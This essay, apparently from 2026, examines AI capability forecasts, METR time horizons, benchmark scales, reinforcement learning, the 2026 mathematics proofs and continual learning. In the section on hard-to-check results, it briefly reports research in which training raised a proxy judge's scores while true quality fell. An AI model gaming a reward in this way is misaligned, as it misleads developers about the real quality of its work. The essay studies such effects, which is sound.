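The estimates are least certain for the strongest models, which matter most for forecasts. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from under 3 hours to about 12 for Opus 4.5, and from 5.3 hours to 66 for Opus 4.6. Cotra explains that only 19 of the software engineering tasks would take people more than eight hours by METR's estimate, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which the model starts to fail. With version 1.1, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but its full title still describes the models' abilities as "getting harder to measure".

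The human times are also uncertain, particularly for long tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. For the tasks that people attempted, the average leaves out everyone who failed, so a task that one person finishes in three hours and three others never finish counts as a three-hour task.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timed people were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Making every task 2.3 times as long moves the trend line up on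 a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

An error of that size in the starting point moves the July 2028 date by about four months, much less than choosing another doubling time would. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's stronger engineers had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

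Another problem is that METR's curve assumes each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same height on METR's chart.

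Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. It substantially changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from around the time of GPT-4, but barely changed those for the strongest models. They don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated each system's ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. So the chart may be a good record of improving ability even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

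The finding matters more for forecasts, which extend the line to tasks that METR hasn't tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship found for tasks of up to about 30 hours should hold for longer ones. If tasks that take a week are nearly as hard as tasks that take a year, as Cotra's argument about dividing projects suggests they might be, AI could progress from one to the other very quickly. If difficulty instead rises faster with length than it does for shorter tasks, because small misunderstandings build up over months, the same improvement in ability will extend the horizon less.

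### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The joint scale that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress can measure improvement even after AI systems reach the maximum score on a single benchmark. Their method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is also behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It comes from educational testing, where examiners use the same approach to compare students who have taken different exams. In a simple version, each AI system has an ability *a*, each benchmark has a difficulty *d*, and the expected score is:

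1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If system A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and system B scores 88%, B's ability is 2 points higher. If B scores 12% on a hard benchmark and system C scores 50%, C is 2 points above B. C is therefore 4 points above A, even though the two never took the same benchmark. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark. With many systems and benchmarks, a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores.

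This extends the record over a much wider range than any one benchmark can, but the points have no obvious meaning outside the scale. An increase of 4 points doesn't correspond to a particular amount of work, so a forecaster who extends the index still has to decide what score would count as human-level. The index also gives each system a single score for ability, which conceals its strengths and weaknesses. A system can gain points by improving at mathematics without getting any better at running a project.

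*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a way to express such a scale in human working time. It derives the difficulty of tasks from the results of AI systems, then calibrates that difficulty using tasks that people have been timed on. This makes it possible to estimate how long people would need for the tasks in a new benchmark without timing anyone on them. The conversion still depends on the original human times, and for tasks longer than the longest timed ones, it has the same problem as extending METR's chart.

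Combining benchmarks also doesn't make them representative of all intellectual work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where many tasks are verifiable. It warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. A forecaster who applies the 3.6-month doubling time to law or management assumes that progress has sped up in those fields too.

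### From tasks to jobs

*Against the METR graph*, from the AI news site Transformer, observes that people often take METR's chart to mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects the idea that a system with an eight-hour horizon could automate all jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite measure of success, while most jobs involve other people, and many of their results can't be scored automatically. METR found that AI did worse on the messier tasks, and that performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

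METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time, so matching the newcomer isn't enough to replace an experienced colleague. Cotra notes that AI agents have done some extremely well-specified work that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or translating a large game into another programming language. The same system can therefore have a much longer time horizon on fully specified work than on work where it has to find out what is wanted.

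Even with clear instructions, human time can be a poor guide to what AI finds difficult. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on operating ordinary computer programs. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour. People do these short tasks easily because they can see and respond to what is on the screen, which agents find difficult. METR has measured similar exponential trends in several other fields, with very different time horizons. For understanding video, human time predicted AI success so weakly that a time horizon meant little.

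METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing good tests is a large part of research, so the first task is more relevant to automating AI research than another coding exercise would be. However, two kinds of task are a small sample, and counting the useful designs doesn't show whether the rejected ones are getting better.

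Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar result when testing six models on tasks from Epoch AI's ordinary work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and practical work. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's time horizons and compares them with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the conversion gives the best system a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, while the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When Naam compares the two estimates for the same models, the gap shrinks to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

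The conversion probably exaggerates the gap. A 50% horizon of 40 hours, as in METR's November results, corresponds to about 8 hours at 80% reliability. That is less than a third of Naam's figure, though still 40 times as long as 12 minutes. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses.

If the horizon for practical work is always a fortieth of the measured one, it will reach any given length 5.3 doublings later, or about 19 months at the November rate. Forecasters could then add this delay to their dates. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If so, the horizon for practical work has a longer doubling time, and forecasts would still be too early after adding a fixed delay. Four months of data from one company can't establish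 this slower rate, just as six models couldn't establish the faster one in early 2025.

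## How training could carry AI beyond human ability

If these trends continue, AI will eventually complete work that no person can, but extrapolation doesn't explain how. One reason for doubt is that pretraining teaches a network to continue text that people have written, so the network should end up about as good as they are. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the board game Go, and Richard Sutton make a similar objection in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that imitation alone can produce superhuman ability in many important fields.

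### Whether imitation sets a ceiling

Predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that scientists who report an experiment only have to write down what happened, whereas a network that predicts their results has to work out what would happen. Similarly, anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a network that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. The network also learns from chemists, lawyers and programmers, and to predict all their writing perfectly, it would have to know more than any one of them.

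This reply has the same weakness as Branwen's argument for scaling, because it describes what a perfect predictor could do, and training may never produce one. A good predictor also reproduces people's mistakes, so it should play like a beginner when it continues a game between two beginners.

In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to imitate chess players could outplay them. A network trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500. The players made different mistakes, so when the network always chose the move it rated most probable, many of the mistakes cancelled out, as they would in a majority vote. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such improvement, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in its training games. A majority vote will rarely find a move that none of the voters would consider,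 so this effect probably can't take a network far beyond the best experts.

### Rewarding results

Reinforcement learning avoids the limit because it scores an attempt by whether it succeeds, even if no person would have made it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version for verifiable tasks. The model attempts the same task several times, for example by writing eight solutions to one mathematical problem, and a program scores each attempt. The algorithm then reinforces the attempts that score above average and discourages the rest. As the model improves, developers can give it harder tasks.

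The strength of each adjustment depends on the attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Rarer successes get more weight, so if only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65.

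If all eight attempts fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only an 8% chance of including a success. On a problem that it solves half the time, 99% of groups include both successes and failures. The difficulty therefore has to rise with the model's ability. Developers also still need pretraining, because imitation makes the model good enough to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning builds on those successes. In some of the systems that Yang and colleagues review, one model invents tasks that are just hard enough for another, so people don't have to write them all.

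DeepMind showed in 2017 how far this process can go in board games. Its program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go or shogi and played against itself. For each position, its network assigned every move a probability and estimated who would win. A search then used these outputs to explore about 800 continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training shifted the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger. Because the program was always its own opponent, the difficulty rose automatically as it improved.

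In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. An experiment with its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, compared self-play with imitation. DeepMind trained a similar network on the games of human experts. That network became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, was beating it within 24 hours of training.

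Silver and Sutton think AI can surpass people in the same way in science and other practical fields. Theorems and technologies that nobody has thought of yet can't be in the training data, so an AI system has to discover them by trying things and observing the results. Their main example outside games is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. They also want scores to come from measurable consequences, such as a student's exam results or a user's resting heart rate, because human judges who score plans in advance will reject good ideas they don't understand.

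Their argument gives a good reason to think that human ability is not a natural limit. It is less convincing about how easily AI will exceed human ability in other fields, because few of them offer an exact checker like AlphaProof's or a perfect simulation like AlphaZero's, which let it play millions of games and get an unambiguous result from each.

### New abilities or greater reliability

Language models also differ from AlphaZero in that they start reinforcement learning with a great deal of ability. Some researchers think the training mainly makes the models use this ability more consistently. To test this, they give models many attempts at each problem, both before and after reinforcement learning. If the trained model has learned something new, it should solve problems that the original can't solve in any number of attempts.

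In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared trained models with the original models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems.

For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. With a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 1% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model will almost certainly solve one and never the other. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models concentrate on solutions they could already produce and narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

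Other experiments the same year found that training could produce new abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on tasks that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. It improved most on the tasks where the original had done worst.

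Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to combine skills. They first taught it a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two operations in a row. The model could then combine more operations than it had in training. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect.

The results are compatible if training creates new abilities only under certain conditions. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue found evidence for this in controlled experiments in late 2025. Reinforcement learning extended what their models could do when pretraining had taught the basic skills and the tasks were slightly too hard for the models. When the models could already do the tasks, it mostly made them more reliable.

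Greater reliability can amount to a new ability on long tasks, because one wrong step can spoil a whole proof. The fact that the original model could have found a solution given enough attempts also means little, because a program that types at random could too. Yue and colleagues found that a short course of reinforcement learning can leave the range of problems a model can solve unchanged or narrower, but their experiments don't establish a limit on what much longer training on increasingly hard tasks can do.

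### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is the best place to look for superhuman results from such training, because a computer can check a finished proof. Mathematicians write these proofs in Lean, a programming language that makes every step explicit.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best AI score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. People contributed the problems and knew the answers, so a perfect score shows that AI can match specialists in many areas of mathematics. To show that it can surpass them, AI has to solve problems that nobody has solved.

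In the same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The proof shows that the equations can lead to infinite speeds if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), this was by far the most important proof an AI model had found.

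OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's staff set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that other people had solved two. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids always flow smoothly, and others tried to disprove it. The staff also assigned easier problems, including a version for fluids without viscosity, described by the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours.

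After this success, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

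The agents also built on earlier human work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that their strategy is closely related to one that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem with AI models for months, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI's method was similar to theirs. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work. It says anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

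Many experts would also have preferred a solution without the outside force, though the problem as written allows the force. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced the stronger result, a solution without it.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians verified the proof with several checking programs the next day.

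Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes setting the direction by combining two very different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and then identifying the corresponding situation in the full problem. Claude then contributed dozens of steps that Alpöge found astonishing. For example, the proof concerns a weighted count of the primes up to a number *X* and repeats a construction called a theta lift. Claude suggested repeating it √*X* times.

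A week earlier, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was 2035, and Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof.

These results refute the claim that AI can't exceed people in mathematics because it learned from them. Nobody had written down either proof, so no model could have copied one. The results are weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. OpenAI's agents briefly tried the Riemann hypothesis in September, along with the other open Millennium problems, but it was proved only in November, by a newer effort with an expert's guidance. Outsiders can't tell whether the guidance or better models made the difference. OpenAI also gives no details of how it trained its model, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

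Famous successes can also overstate AI's ability if AI happens to solve the problems that are easiest for it. OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes partly because it looked the most promising. Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis result largely removes this doubt, because people had singled out solving that problem decades in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

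### Mathematics beyond proof

Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) argues that proving theorems is only part of what mathematicians do, and that their most important work is asking good questions and opening new fields. There are more possible mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering at most a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

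Ord saw very little evidence that AI could do this. Researchers have no good benchmark for questions, so they also have no good training data or verifiable reward. Creating a field is even harder. Ord thinks that someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet no one thought of them for two thousand years. But Ord says these abilities may arrive very quickly.

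Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts that progress has been fastest where results are easy to check, but argues that even if AI can't ask powerful questions, it still managed to solve a Millennium problem. Patel thinks this matters even more for AI research, where companies care much more about whether a method works than about theory. Other mathematicians expect AI to gain the remaining abilities too. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, starts from the premise that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of the subject.

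Ord and Patel can both be right. AI can be very useful without choosing its own questions, but human-level AI, by most definitions, would have to choose them about as well as people do. With the Riemann proof, AI came a little closer to doing so. Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge supplied the original connection, but Claude extended it a long way. A proof of that length also requires choosing many intermediate statements worth proving, and reinforcement learning can reward useful choices when they lead to a finished proof.

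No such check exists for a new field, which may take decades to show its value. Even the Riemann proof has not yet given mathematicians much understanding. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", says the mathematician Kevin Buzzard (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

### When results are hard to check

Other work has the same problem to a greater degree, most simply when results are slow to check. Suppose a model needs a million scored attempts to learn a skill, and developers can run 1,000 attempts at a time. If each check is a software test that takes ten seconds, they finish in under three hours. If it is a laboratory experiment that takes a week, they need about 19 years. A simulation can speed this up, but the model then learns what works in the simulation, which may not work in the laboratory.

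An unreliable checker can be worse than a slow one. If 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of these along with 5% of the wrong ones, only about one in six accepted attempts is correct. Training then mostly reinforces mistakes. Harder tasks produce fewer correct attempts, so they require a more accurate checker.

For work with no exact answer, developers often use another model to score the output. These scores only approximate what the developers want, so training can raise them without improving the work. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. They treated one large model's scores as the truth, trained smaller models to predict them, and then trained a language model to get high scores from the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores eventually fell.

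Yang and colleagues describe methods that need no outside judge, such as rewarding a model for giving the answer that most of its attempts reach. That method reinforces any mistake the model makes consistently. When models also write their own tasks, the tasks can become repetitive or unsolvable, and a model's scores may keep rising on its own measure while they stagnate on independent tests. Yang and colleagues present a system that reliably generates its own tasks, environments and rewards as an ideal that nobody has reached.

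Developers would need far fewer checks if skills learned on verifiable tasks carried over to other work. There is some evidence that they do, but the training method makes a large difference. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. But when the researchers trained the same model only on mathematics, reinforcement learning preserved or improved its other abilities, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged them.

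Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared six kinds of reasoning task the same year. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training tasks came from other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved much less unless the training included similar tasks. The researchers suggested that transfer works best in subjects that are common in pretraining, where the model already has knowledge to draw on. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model also learned to combine skills in a different kind of task if it already knew the basic skills.

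However, all of these tasks have answers that a program can check, so they can't show whether training on proofs improves judgment in management or politics. METR's November tests, in which models designed no useful evaluations of other models, suggest that such transfer was still limited. Williams thinks AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Speed, copies and teams

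AI might also surpass people without becoming better than an expert at any single step, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, and continuously. If all 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 human working years. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million worth, were for Navier–Stokes.

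Copies are also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 13-fold a year since 2023. At the lowest of these rates, the price of one copy today would buy 125 equally capable copies in three years. They list teams of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that AI also has an advantage in sharing knowledge. People pass on what they know slowly, through language and demonstration. Identical copies of a network can learn from different data and then combine the changes to their parameters, so each copy gains what all of them have learned. Developers already do this during training, when thousands of chips process different examples and pool the results, but today's models don't normally do it while in use.

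Copies of a model share its weaknesses as well as its knowledge, so a thousand copies won't solve a problem that the model fails every time. Combining different models also helps less than one might expect. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong in one large set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Whether a team of agents helps also depends on the task. Yubin Kim and colleagues tested 180 arrangements of agents in late 2025. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The models tested are now out of date, but people also find sequential work hard to divide.

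Naam's figures for practical work show why checking matters so much to teams of agents. They imply that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 12 minutes. A ten-hour project contains 50 such tasks. If all 50 must be right and nobody checks them, the agents have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of completing the project. If a perfect checker allows up to three independent attempts at each task, the chance rises to about two in three. Mathematics has such a checker, which helps explain why large teams of agents have done so well there.

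In 2014, Naam raised a more general doubt about large teams. Naam argued that companies such as Intel were already a kind of superhuman intelligence, with tens of thousands of people and vast numbers of computers working together to design better chips. Yet their progress was steady and never explosive, because each improvement was harder to find than the last. The comparison is imperfect, since Intel can't copy its best engineer 10,000 times or let the copies pool what they learn, but it is still a good reason not to assume that 10,000 AI agents will make progress 10,000 times as fast as one.

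## Whether AI must learn from experience as people do

Critics of current methods point to two differences between models and people. The first is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given number of examples, which seems to be far higher in people. The second is continual learning. People keep improving throughout their working lives, whereas developers freeze a model's parameters before they release it, so even if a company runs 10,000 copies, none of them learns anything lasting from its work. A model that did learn something every day could still need far more examples than a person does.

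### How many words a person needs

Patel quantifies the first difference in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference. That is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the difference is 50,000-fold for one trained on 10 trillion.

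The brain's size can't explain much of the gap between how much data people and models need. Larger networks do need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, compared with the roughly 5 trillion parameters that Patel attributes to leading models. But by the refitted scaling law, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.0815 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.0752. Unlimited parameters would remove the first amount, so the second could rise to 0.1567 without changing the total. Training would then take about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, a sevenfold reduction (Patel gets about tenfold from the original paper's constants). The model would still need over 900 times as many words as a person.

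Readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay objected that this compares people and models at equal loss, although people are poor at predicting the next token. Nobody knows how many words a network would need to match the abilities a person has after 200 million. To learn grammar, it may need no more than a child does. The 2023 BabyLM Challenge was a competition to train models on at most 100 million words. In tests that mostly covered grammar and language understanding, the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words.

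A word count also leaves out most of what people take in. Patel estimates that including the other senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but notes that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent.

People also start with whatever evolution built in. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or an enemy. Players took more than twenty minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under two for the original. Much of what looks like fast learning is therefore prior knowledge, though the players could have acquired it in childhood. Patel doubts that evolution supplied much knowledge directly, because the genome can hold so little. It may instead have supplied good settings for the learning process and good signals about what to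 learn.

Ilya Sutskever made a related point in November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. It can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. If people learn these quickly too, they probably have a better general learning method.

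The comparison also leaves out how much more a model knows than a person. No person has read the law, medicine and software of dozens of countries, and a model needs a lot of text to cover them. Patel replies that this breadth doesn't explain why each additional skill takes so much training. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without that much help. Reinforcement learning can also use hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem, while a student may try a textbook problem once or twice.

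A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars need vastly more. Part of this gap exists because the teenager already has 16 years of experience with moving objects, which the 20-hour figure leaves out. But prior experience doesn't explain the whole gap, because no known algorithm can take 16 years of general experience and then learn to drive in 20 hours.

Poor sample efficiency need not prevent human-level AI, as Patel accepts. It would be absurd to train a person who had to read all the public code on the internet to become a competent programmer, but training a model this way can be worthwhile because the company pays for it once and then uses the model in billions of sessions. This works only where training examples exist, and there are none for much of what an employee learns.

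### Why a frozen model might fall short of an employee

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave models' inability to learn from experience as people do as the main reason for expecting a longer wait for AI that transforms the economy. Patel had spent over a hundred hours on tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. Although these were short tasks involving only language, Patel rated the models five out of ten at them. Human editors had also started out imperfect, but they had become extremely good by noticing small things about the audience and Patel's taste. There was no way to give a model that kind of experience.

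Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher then writes instructions for the next student. No instructions, however good, would let a beginner play well on the first try. Patel therefore thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even though models could do many of the individual tasks in those jobs.

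The essay is strongest on jobs that depend on unwritten local knowledge. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that something other than an inability to learn on the job usually held models back. At the time, models couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours for a task, which is too little time to learn much on the job. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) with some reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had made this into an easy-to-use product.

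Sutton makes a more basic objection in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. He argues that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. It is trained only to predict the next token, and Sutton doesn't count this as a goal because the prediction changes nothing outside the model. Without a goal, he argues, no reply is right or wrong, so the model can't discover from a conversation that it made a mistake. It can answer a question about what a user will probably do next, but it doesn't change if the user does something else. Sutton wants an agent that acts, observes the consequences and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, throughout its life.

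Patel answered that models do adjust within a task, for example when they abandon a failing approach to a mathematical problem, and that reinforcement learning gives them the goal of solving it. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because a system there works out the consequences of known rules, while in the physical world it first has to learn what its actions cause.

They also disagreed about whether imitation is a sensible place to start. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

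His description fits pretraining well but current models less well, because developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards success. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute him, since he had already treated mathematics as a separate case. His objection still applies in that models stop learning when they are released and get most of their rewards from exercises rather than from the work itself.

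Sutskever thinks models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to something different. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model with excellent test scores may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

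Sutskever thinks continual learning also changes what developers should try to build. In his view, a person isn't an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack most of their society's knowledge and learn what each job requires. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could become a doctor or a programmer but has to learn the work first.

### The big world hypothesis

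Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that developers can't avoid the problem by putting every useful skill into the model before release. According to their "big world hypothesis", no agent can come close to matching the complexity of its surroundings, if only because they include many other agents. An agent can therefore store only a rough approximation of the world, which it has to keep adjusting to suit its present surroundings.

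In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Engineers would have to understand how such a drone should fly before they could make artificial training data for it, but they wouldn't have to if the drone learned from its own flights. He also describes people who lose their sense of how their body is positioned. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A frozen model, which no longer learns, could not replace such a basic skill.

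Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalized the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. They treat the agent as a small program running inside a much larger computation, its environment. The agent has less capacity than its environment however large the agent grows. They show that it does worse if it ever stops learning.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The agent's objective is "interactivity", which measures how well it keeps adapting its behaviour, so an agent that stops adapting is bound to score badly. An agent could also do worse than the best possible agent and still do better than every person, since people have limited brains too. Finally, the mathematics requires only that something stored in the agent keeps changing, and a frozen network with a growing set of notes could meet that condition. The hypothesis gives a good reason to expect that any fixed model will become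 outdated, but not that this will happen before its developer trains the next one.

### Why new learning damages old abilities

Continual learning might seem easy to add, since developers could simply leave gradient descent running after release. The trouble is that a network stores many things in the same parameters. Consider a tiny model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and two inputs, *x* and *y*:

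output = *a* × *x* + *b* × *y*

Suppose the model has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, with *a* and *b* both equal to 1. It then trains on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. Only *a* affects this answer, so gradient descent raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* alone. The model now gets the new fact right but gives 4 for the old one. It could have fit both facts with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, but the new example contained no information about what the model had to preserve.

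A neural network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network forgot the first set of sums as it learned the second. The standard remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, and companies can keep improving a model this way in large training runs. But mixing in old data for every small update is expensive, and a single user's corrections are few and unreliable.

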